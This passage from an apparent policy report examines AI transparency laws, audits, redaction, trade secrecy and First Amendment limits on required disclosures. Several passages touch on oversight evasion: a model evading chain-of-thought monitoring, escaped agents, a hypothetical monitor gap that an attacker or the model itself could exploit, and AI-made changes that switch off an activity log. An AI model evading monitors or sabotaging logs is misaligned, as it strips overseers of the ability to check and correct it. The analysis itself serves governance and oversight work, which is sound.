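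The law gives officials some means of punishing false reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its own safety framework. While drafting the law, legislators exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

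The company in the example could say that the 12% was an honest mistake. That might not be enough, because a statement has to be reasonable as well as sincere, and a careful company would check the main figure in a report on biological weapons. Leaving out the test could also make the report misleading, but the attorney general would first have to find out that the test existed.

Officials can also hold a large developer to its published framework, which works best when the framework makes specific promises. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply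 to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but anyone could compare the model's result with the published limit. Most promises in these frameworks are much less precise, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

### The Midas Project's allegation about Astra

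In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that also published Gallagher's essay, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI made the promise at issue in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework describes risk tiers from one to three and covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for any of the three releases. Its system cards also had no sections matching the four categories.

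OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how those practices correspond to particular legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's escaped agents had drawn attention to in July.

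OpenAI's promise is worded more loosely than the accusation suggests. OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring a model after release, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. In firmer passages, OpenAI states that it currently estimates the probability and severity of loss-of-control risks, reviews the tiers in each category before accepting a risk, and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

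The allegation is therefore stronger in some categories than in others. It looks weak on manipulation, since there was no tier to publish. On cyberattacks, the gap is mostly a difference in labels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical", the highest level in the company's older framework, because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This is very close to the newer framework's description of Tier 3.

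The most serious gap concerns loss of control. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, though Astra was less likely than an earlier model to break safety and security restrictions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the ability to evade such monitoring as one mark of a Tier 2 model, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI thinks Astra has reached Tier 2.

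There are at least three possible explanations, with different legal consequences:

- OpenAI assigned a tier and did not publish it. It may then have failed to summarise the results of its assessment, as SB 53 requires.
- It never assessed loss of control under the new framework. It may then have broken its own promise, which is a separate violation.
- It made the assessment but decided that a tier was not practicable. It could then argue that it had kept its promise, provided that the published test results were an adequate summary.

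Only the company's internal records could show which is right. If each release counted as one violation, California could collect at most $3 million.

Officials do not appear to have acted on this allegation by early December. The attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, but it concerned incidents involving the company's models. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) added in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. The state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other statutes. The attorney general complains in the lawsuit that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, even an official with subpoena power may struggle to obtain the records needed to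 settle a question like this one.

The dispute resembles the Midas Project's earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated that model a high cybersecurity risk but had not added certain safeguards. It told Fortune that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" about this. In both cases the company wrote the rule, then offered its own interpretation when accused of breaking it. A court could reject that interpretation, but none has yet had the chance.

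### What independent gradings measure

Several outside groups grade AI developers. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded safety frameworks in December 2025. That month, Wan, Klyman and colleagues published *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* covers safety practice more broadly.

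| Grading | What it grades | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Written commitments in 12 safety frameworks | From 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Information disclosed by 13 companies | From 14 to 95 out of 100, with an average of about 40 |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practice in six areas, including risk assessment and governance | Letter grades, with Anthropic first and Mistral last |

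Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, giving a supporting quotation and their reasons, so a company can identify exactly which judgment it disputes. Anthropic scored highest and Cohere lowest. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the use of standards from older industries cannot fully explain the low scores.

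Many of the commitments were too vague for anyone to check. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step, or would take it "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as pausing development. OpenAI's later promise to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" is similarly vague. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

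These percentages measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a thin document would score low, and a careless one could score high by making promises it did not keep. The benchmark also follows earlier work by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, so the graders were partly using their own standard. Another group might reasonably weight the criteria differently.

The Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses, on subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the model. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was lower than the previous year's 58, but part of the drop may come from new questions and newly included companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so it is not clear evidence that the same companies became more secretive.

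The index measures publication and some kinds of completeness, but its graders usually cannot confirm that what a company discloses is true. A high score also doesn't show that a model is safe. A company could earn most of the points by publishing a full account of a dangerous model that it had released with hardly any safeguards, and another could earn few because it said almost nothing about a harmless translation tool.

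The Future of Life Institute comes closest to grading conduct. In July 2026 it ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, citing the company's broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Two months later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out risk assessments it had promised. Both could be right, because a company can run more tests than its rivals and still not publish a result that its framework calls for. Outside graders also depend heavily on what a company publishes, so none of these scores could have exposed the missing biological test in the example.

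### Whistleblowers and government tests

An employee could expose a false disclosure. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who reveal significant health and safety risks from frontier models, according to the Governor of California (2025). Whistleblowing is one of the few ways the state can learn about a result that a company has left out.

Whistleblowing is not a reliable check, because it depends on someone both seeing the problem and being willing to risk a career over it. The definition of who counts as a whistleblower can also be narrow. The Illinois General Assembly text defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would probably include a biologist who ran a test missing from the disclosure, but it might not include a web editor who noticed that a published figure differed from the one in the draft.

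Government testers can check a result without relying on the company's account. The EU's AI Office can do this, though its small staff limits how many models it can examine. The American state laws do not require developers to submit models for government testing. Federal testing happens mainly through voluntary arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department.

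The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI proposal for federal rules, points out that experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even cyber and biological capabilities. OpenAI's proposal would have the federal centre develop such methods together with the companies it measures. That would give the centre expertise it needs, but also give the companies a say in how hard the tests are. Until there are agreed methods, a company and a well-staffed government laboratory could test the same model honestly and get different answers, and neither result would prove the other false.

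Weak verification is common elsewhere too. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it could miss testing that governments keep confidential.

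### Whether to make audits compulsory

In California and New York, a large developer that used no outside evaluators can say so in its transparency report and still comply. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

The difference is largely political. SB 1047 would have required audits in California, but it was vetoed. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* says that SB 53 is what the state's political process would accept and that it provides only "disclosure of intentions". New York then followed California.

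The case for compulsory audits goes roughly like this:

1. A developer has commercial reasons to present its model in a favourable light.
2. Officials rarely investigate without grounds for suspicion, and a convincing false report gives them none.
3. An auditor examines the records every year, whether or not anybody suspects anything.
4. The companies with most to hide are the least likely to invite an auditor voluntarily.
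5. The law should therefore require all large developers to have one.

The Astra dispute supports the third step. Under the Illinois law, an auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor at OpenAI could therefore ask for the loss-of-control assessment of Astra and see whether it existed. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The audit also covers the ban on false statements, because that ban is in the same part of the Act, but it does not directly cover incident reports, which are in another part.

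Opponents can accept most of this and still think an audit requirement comes too soon. They argue that an audit is only as good as the auditors and their methods, and that both are in short supply. The Institute for Security and Technology says that third-party audits depend on a body of certified assessors that does not yet exist. If a law forces companies to hire auditors anyway, the public may mistake an expensive sign-off for proof of safety. Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

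The shortage of qualified auditors seems a more serious objection to audits than the cost. Suppose an audit takes ten specialists half a year, or about 10,000 hours, and costs $4 million at $400 an hour. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.008% for one with revenue of $50 billion. But auditing eight companies at once would take 80 specialists, more than twice the number in the EU's evaluation unit when its powers took effect, and many people with the right skills already work for the companies that need auditing.

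The same shortage makes it hard to keep auditors independent. Illinois forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and a company may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient.

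The field is also small, and experts move between its organizations. Since working on the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Michael Chen has joined the California agency that receives incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI. These moves don't show that their work was biased. A strict rule against past or future ties to developers would exclude many qualified auditors.

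Gallagher raises a different problem, which is that an auditor who checks a company against a weak framework will probably find that it complied. Gallagher says Anthropic wrote a thinner document for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect and kept its more detailed commitments in a separate policy that is not legally binding. Gallagher would prefer something like financial auditing, where an expert body writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight. Ball says that leaving the standards open is arguably a strength of SB 53, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones.

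California has since begun building a supply of auditors without requiring companies to use them. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI itself has asked Congress for mandatory independent assessment.

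Illinois appears to be right, mainly because of its timing. Its governor signed the law almost 18 months before the audits begin, and a fixed deadline gives people more reason to train as auditors than a voluntary scheme does. The first audits may be poor, but they should at least catch plain breaches, such as a company never doing an assessment it promised. California and New York would also benefit, because their officials could read the published audit reports.

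### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have already given outsiders access, though no law requires it. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

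In November, OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People with this kind of access could discover the missing test in the example by talking to the staff who ran it and looking at results the company never published. They can also ask whether a company's precautions are any good, while an Illinois auditor mainly asks whether the company followed its own rules. But the agreed scope can limit what they see, so a group that OpenAI invited to study how it monitors its agents might never see its biological tests. A delay could matter just as much if the report came out months after people started using the model.

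METR is also less independent than a bank examiner, who works for a public authority and cannot be removed by the bank. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and the company could presumably decide not to renew the arrangement after a critical report. That would look bad, which gives the evaluators some protection. A legislature could give them more by making access a legal duty and letting a regulator choose who gets it. METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare their practices directly, but any blind spot in its methods could affect what the public learns about both.

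## What developers may keep secret

Some facts about a dangerous model do not belong in a public report. If a model gave testers instructions for growing a pathogen, the public should learn that it could do so, but publishing the instructions would make nobody safer. Developers give three main reasons for withholding information: competitors could copy their methods, attackers could exploit the details of their safeguards, and, in the United States, the Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak.

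### Trade secrets

A developer could defend trade secrecy in four steps:

1. Developers spend a great deal of money on finding better ways to train and test models.
2. Competitors could copy those methods cheaply if developers had to publish them.
3. Developers would then have less reason to look for new methods, including safer ones.
4. Disclosure laws should therefore let developers leave their methods out.

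This argument is convincing for a training technique that a competitor could start using the next day, but much less so for most of what a risk report contains. As Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Suppose a developer finds that its model often gives dangerous advice about drug doses. Publishing that finding might drive customers away, mainly because it shows a flaw in the model, but it would hardly help a competitor build a product.

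Training data is a harder case. xAI is suing California over a law that makes developers describe their data. The company argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Margoni and King think that most large training collections would fail the EU test, because developers assemble them from public material that others in the field could also obtain. They think developers have a better claim to secrecy for the recipe, meaning the rules for selecting sources, and for specialised collections such as medical images labelled by experts. They also doubt that a competitor could work out the recipe from a list of datasets, since many recipes would produce a similar list.

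Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality* gives an example of how a company can describe its training data while keeping its methods secret. The company might write that it trained its model on about 10 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from public news sites between 2015 and 2023, copies of Wikipedia, and a cleaned selection of social media posts. A newspaper could tell from this that the company may have used its articles, but a competitor would not learn how the company cleaned the posts or weighted each source.

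The fourth step also leaves open who decides whether something is a trade secret. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, the firm behind it cited trade secrecy. The EU's highest court held that a company cannot defeat such a request just by claiming secrecy, and that an authority or court must weigh the competing interests in each case. The case concerned data protection law, but Margoni and King argue for the same approach under the AI Act. The company would have to justify its claim, and an authority would decide and record its reasons. They warn that companies could otherwise, in effect, approve their own secrecy claims.

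Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess a risk and use their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. A critic in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. Margoni and King read Article 78 more favourably. They think it mainly restricts what officials may pass on, and does not release a company from its own duty to disclose. Their reading fits the text better, although a company with good lawyers could still cause long delays by disputing what is necessary.

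### Information that would help an attacker

The security argument depends on three premises: a detailed description of a safeguard shows people how to get around it, some readers will try to, and a company cannot take the description back once they have it. Developers should therefore keep such details out of public documents.

Suppose a company's monitoring software reads only the first 5,000 words of each conversation. Anyone who learned this could put a forbidden request after word 5,000. The argument for keeping this limit secret is very strong, and even the company's own model might exploit the gap if it had access to the report.

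Other safety information is less risky to disclose. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations by users or the model. A company can usually explain the principles it trains a model to follow without exposing a particular weakness, but describing the exact setup of its monitoring software is more dangerous.

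Secrecy also hides flaws from people who might help fix them. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found others after Anthropic and OpenAI gave them access to unpublished versions of the companies' safeguards. These cases support sharing the details with trusted outsiders rather than publishing them.

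The argument for secrecy is weakest when a company uses it to hide whether a safeguard exists or works. Disclosing that nobody has tried to defeat the monitoring software might encourage an attacker slightly, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model has good reason to want to know. The need for secrecy can also pass. Once the company has fixed its monitoring software so that it reads whole conversations, it can usually describe the old flaw safely.

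### Redaction in California and the EU

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. According to the text in AGORA, the developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the removed information for five years.

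A developer could comply by writing, "We have removed two paragraphs on how we select conversations for review, because people could use them to avoid review." Writing only "removed for security reasons" would probably not be enough, because readers would have no idea what is missing.

No official has to approve a redaction in advance, and the developer does not have to send the state an unredacted copy. Large developers need to publish only summaries of their risk assessments, so they could omit an awkward detail without marking it as a redaction, provided that the summary was not misleading.

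The state must also protect confidential information. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries on internal use to staff with a specific need to see them. Officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing incident reports to other parts of government. These precautions matter because an agency that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for hackers.

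Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories must give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, unless national security laws require redactions. The Code lets them omit details that would weaken safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information", from any summary they publish. That phrase sounds broader than "trade secrets", and the Code does not require companies to mark or explain what they removed.

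In California, readers should be able to see that a company has redacted something, but officials may never see what it was. EU officials receive the full report, but the public may not know that a summary leaves out something important. A legislature could fix both problems by requiring developers to give the regulator a full copy and to mark and explain any redactions in the public version.

### Models at work inside the company

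Developers increasingly use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. The laws require developers to send officials some information about this internal use, but don't specify much about what it must include. Charnock and colleagues propose a more specific list. Their proposal also covers internally used models that are available to the public, because a model with access to a company's training software can do damage there whether or not it has been released.

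| Category | What the company would report | Risk of publishing it | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills; the share of internal computing that goes to these models | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own work | Publish general figures, some after a delay; give exact ones to regulators |
| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they work without human direction | Competitors learn about working methods; the public may object to how little people supervise | Publish a general description; show trusted outsiders the details |
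| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; attempts to defeat them | Attackers, or a model with harmful goals, learn where the gaps are | Describe safeguards broadly in public; send specifics through secure channels |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Weak controls embarrass the company, which may then avoid examining itself | Publish a summary; let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

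This answer is a form of tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and regulators or auditors get the sensitive detail. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner after significantly changing how they use the models.

They recommend starting with four disclosures that they think would be useful and carry little risk. A company would describe the worrying behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, and its safeguards. It would also report what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how those reviews are done.

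Some companies already publish comparable details, so keeping such details secret is partly a choice. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that its staff reported being four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model, and that it set aside 24 hours to test the model's behaviour before using it widely inside the company.

Tiered disclosure protects trade secrets and security well, but it does less to spare companies embarrassment. A company that hides a weak control from the public must still show it to a regulator, who may demand changes. Charnock and colleagues accept this and think finding weaknesses early is worth the discomfort.

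They also think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record that others can use against them later. This seems optimistic, since they also expect companies to be reluctant to reveal poor practices, and a written record is useful only if somebody can compare it with what happened. They acknowledge that outsiders would find many of the reports hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they point to a METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models.

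### One item in three versions

Suppose AI models made 10,000 changes to a company's training software in three months. Human experts reviewed all 6,000 changes to the software's most sensitive parts and a random tenth of the other 4,000, for a total of 6,400 (64%). An automated monitor was supposed to check the remaining 3,600, but it failed for nine days.

| Reader | What the company writes |
|---|---|
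| The public | "Experts reviewed 64% of the changes that AI models made to our training software. An automated monitor checked the rest, except during a nine-day failure. Two harmful changes got through, and we have reversed them. We have left out how we choose changes for review, because a model could use this to avoid it." |
| An auditor | "Experts reviewed all 6,000 changes to the most sensitive parts of the software and a random 10% of the other 4,000 changes. The attached log lists each change, its reviewer and the monitor's result. You may choose any 200 changes to re-examine, and interview the reviewers." |
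| A regulator | "From 3 to 11 August, 360 changes took effect without any check. Two of them switched off part of our activity log. We have raised our estimate of the risk of sabotage from low to moderate, and will stop accepting unreviewed changes whenever the monitor fails. The full review rules are attached." |

The auditor gets the records needed to check the figures, and the regulator gets what it needs to decide whether to intervene. The public version has less detail but leads readers to the same conclusion, that the company's checks mostly worked but had one important failure. Leaving out the nine-day failure would make the sentence about the monitor misleading. The company might also prefer to leave out the two harmful changes, but competitors and attackers could do very little with that information.

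### The right not to be made to speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to punish speech, and also its power to force people or companies to speak. This gives developers a third objection to disclosure laws:

1. A company has a right to decide what it says about its products.
2. A risk report makes it describe dangers it would rather not discuss, often in categories that the state has chosen.
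3. Experts disagree about many of those dangers.
4. A state should need a very good reason to make a company take a position on a disputed question.

A state needs a stronger or weaker reason to require disclosure, depending on which of three tests a court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the tests for lawmakers. Strict scrutiny is the usual test for a law that tells a speaker what to say, and states rarely pass it. The state must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts can use the easier *Central Hudson* test, from a 1980 case. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary.

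The easiest test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer* (1985). Under it, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement reasonably serves the state's interest and does not impose an undue burden. In that case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose the possible costs.

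The Supreme Court limited this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required certain anti-abortion pregnancy centres to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

Lower courts have since disagreed about how much controversy makes a required warning unlawful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let a city require shops to warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose people to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. But courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disputed the risk. An AI developer could similarly argue that scientists dispute the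 risk of losing control of a model.

### What the courts have done with company reports

The social media case *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) has worried drafters of AI laws because it concerned reports rather than short warnings. A trial judge had upheld California's law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies address politically fraught topics in terms chosen by the state. The judges suggested California could still make a company disclose its existing moderation policies. The state settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting rules.

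Another Ninth Circuit case may be closer to AI risk reporting. California required online services to assess and report the risks their products pose to children. The court blocked the requirement under strict scrutiny because it made businesses give opinions about harmful content. The reports were meant for officials, so a state cannot assume that keeping a report confidential will overcome a free-speech objection.

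California's AB 2013, the law that xAI is challenging, asks for more ordinary facts. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including its sources, size and collection dates, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works. An illustrator could use the summary to identify a dataset worth checking, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

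xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law violated its free-speech rights, was unconstitutionally vague and would destroy its trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A user might reasonably want to know, for instance, whether a developer had trained its model on medical data.

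Bernal thought the required disclosures might well satisfy *Zauderer*, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning but had not shown that it was likely to. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he also criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He ruled only on xAI's request to block the law temporarily, so the company can still produce better evidence.

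xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, took California's side. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about products. On 18 November 2026 xAI again asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision. Popular AI found no ruling as of 28 November, and the law remains in force.

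The result will not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional, but federal judges in California would have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in any challenge to it. Federal courts in New York and Illinois are in other circuits and could rule differently.

### Two sentences a law might require

Suppose a state wants developers to publish one of these sentences about a new model:

- "In our tests, this model broke into 14 of 50 simulated company networks without human help."
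- "This model poses an unacceptable danger to society."

The first has a good chance under *Zauderer*. It describes a product for sale, and a bank choosing a model would want the information. People may disagree about how realistic the simulated networks were, but anyone with the test records can count the break-ins. The burden is small if the company has already run the tests. A judge who followed Bernal would instead apply *Central Hudson* and ask whether the state could achieve its aim by requiring less. The sentence would probably pass that test too, since it is hard to think of a much shorter way to inform the bank.

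The second sentence would probably fail in court. "Unacceptable" is a judgment about how much risk people should tolerate, and no test result can settle it. A developer that considered its model safe would have to publish the state's opinion as its own. A court might not even treat the sentence as commercial speech, and the requirement would then have to survive strict scrutiny.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts, connect them to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A state could follow this advice and still learn how dangerous a developer thinks its model is. It could require a statement such as, "We compared this model with the limit in our own safety framework and concluded that it exceeds the limit." This statement reports the company's own judgment, and whether the company reached that judgment is a fact.

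SB 53 mostly takes this approach, because it requires large developers to summarise assessments they made under frameworks they wrote. That resembles the disclosure of existing policies that the Ninth Circuit seemed willing to allow in *X Corp.* But the state chose the catastrophic risks that the frameworks must address, and a developer could compare its risk summaries to the reports under the children's law. SB 53 still looks easier to defend than that law, because it concerns what a company's own product can do and does not require the company to judge other people's speech.

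## Making risk reports understandable to non-technical readers

A developer can publish everything the law requires in a document that few people outside the industry can follow. For example, the sentence "the model may evade chain-of-thought monitoring under adversarial conditions" may be true and informative to a safety researcher, but a headteacher deciding whether pupils may use the model would learn almost nothing from it.

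A reader without technical training should be able to learn from a risk report what could go wrong, how likely that is, how bad it would be and what anyone can do about it. This is different from the goal of "explainable AI" research, which is to show how a model reached a particular output. For example, some hospital software warns doctors that a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An explanation of one alert might be that the patient's temperature and heart rate had both risen. A risk report would include how many cases of sepsis the software misses, and in which patients. A developer can count the missed cases without being able to explain a single alert, so the fact that nobody fully understands how large models work does not excuse an obscure risk report.

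### Readable, understood and usable

Readability formulas look only at the length of words and sentences. One of the best known, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "The risk is low when the guard is on" has nine words of one syllable each. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59, or about −0.3, which is below the first year of school. But even an adult couldn't tell from it what the risk is, how low it is or who switches on the guard.

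Readers have understood a text when they can answer questions about it correctly, ideally in their own words. Aleecia McDonald, Robert Reeder and colleagues tested comprehension in 2009 by asking 749 internet users questions about the privacy policies of six companies. Users did not give better answers about the policies with better readability scores.

Even a reader who understands a report may not be able to use it. A bookkeeper might understand that an AI agent entered wrong figures in 3 of 100 test runs but not know what to do about it. If the report adds that nearly all the errors involved foreign currencies, the bookkeeper can check those entries and spend less time on the rest.

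### What different readers have to decide

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs from the report |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to rely on an answer, or hand a task to an agent | Which tasks go wrong, how often, and what to check |
| Parent | Whether a child may use a chatbot, and with which settings | How the chatbot responds when a child mentions self-harm, and what the parental controls block |
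| Worker | Whether to object to a tool that an employer has introduced | What mistakes the tool makes about people in similar jobs, and who can correct them |
| Journalist | Whether a test result is news | How it compares with earlier and rival models, and where the evidence is |
| Legislator | Whether existing rules are adequate | How bad the worst case is, how sure the developer is, and what nobody has tested |

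A single document is unlikely to serve all of these people. System cards and model cards mainly serve engineers. Every expert interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand a model card or know how to act on it.

### The model cards in American health records

A US health rule shows the importance of identifying the right reader. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 "source attributes". These include who paid for the tool, which patients it suits, what data it learned from and how well it performs. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such records. *Healthcare Reform*, a guide from the Alabama chapter of HIMSS,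 a health technology society, says the descriptions had to be in plain language. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

On 26 October 2026, the federal health department issued a final rule removing the requirement, and the change takes effect on 28 December. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the department's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and other federal rules cover the safety of algorithms. The rule also cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, and the department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion.

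The department is probably right about clinicians, since a doctor on a night shift has no time to read 31 entries. But a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some said the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. Those staff can still ask a vendor for the information, but will have to negotiate it into each contract. The department could instead have kept the 31 entries for them and given the doctor one line, such as "misses about 30 of every 100 cases of sepsis".

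### The Impact Assessment Card

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most useful direct test of a short format for reporting AI risks. The researchers, most of them at Nokia Bell Labs, a company laboratory, began with three hour-long focus groups of four people each. The participants were five AI developers, three compliance experts and four people with neither job. They read a report on an imaginary system that uses security cameras to find crime hotspots, discussed what a short card should do, and each sketched one.

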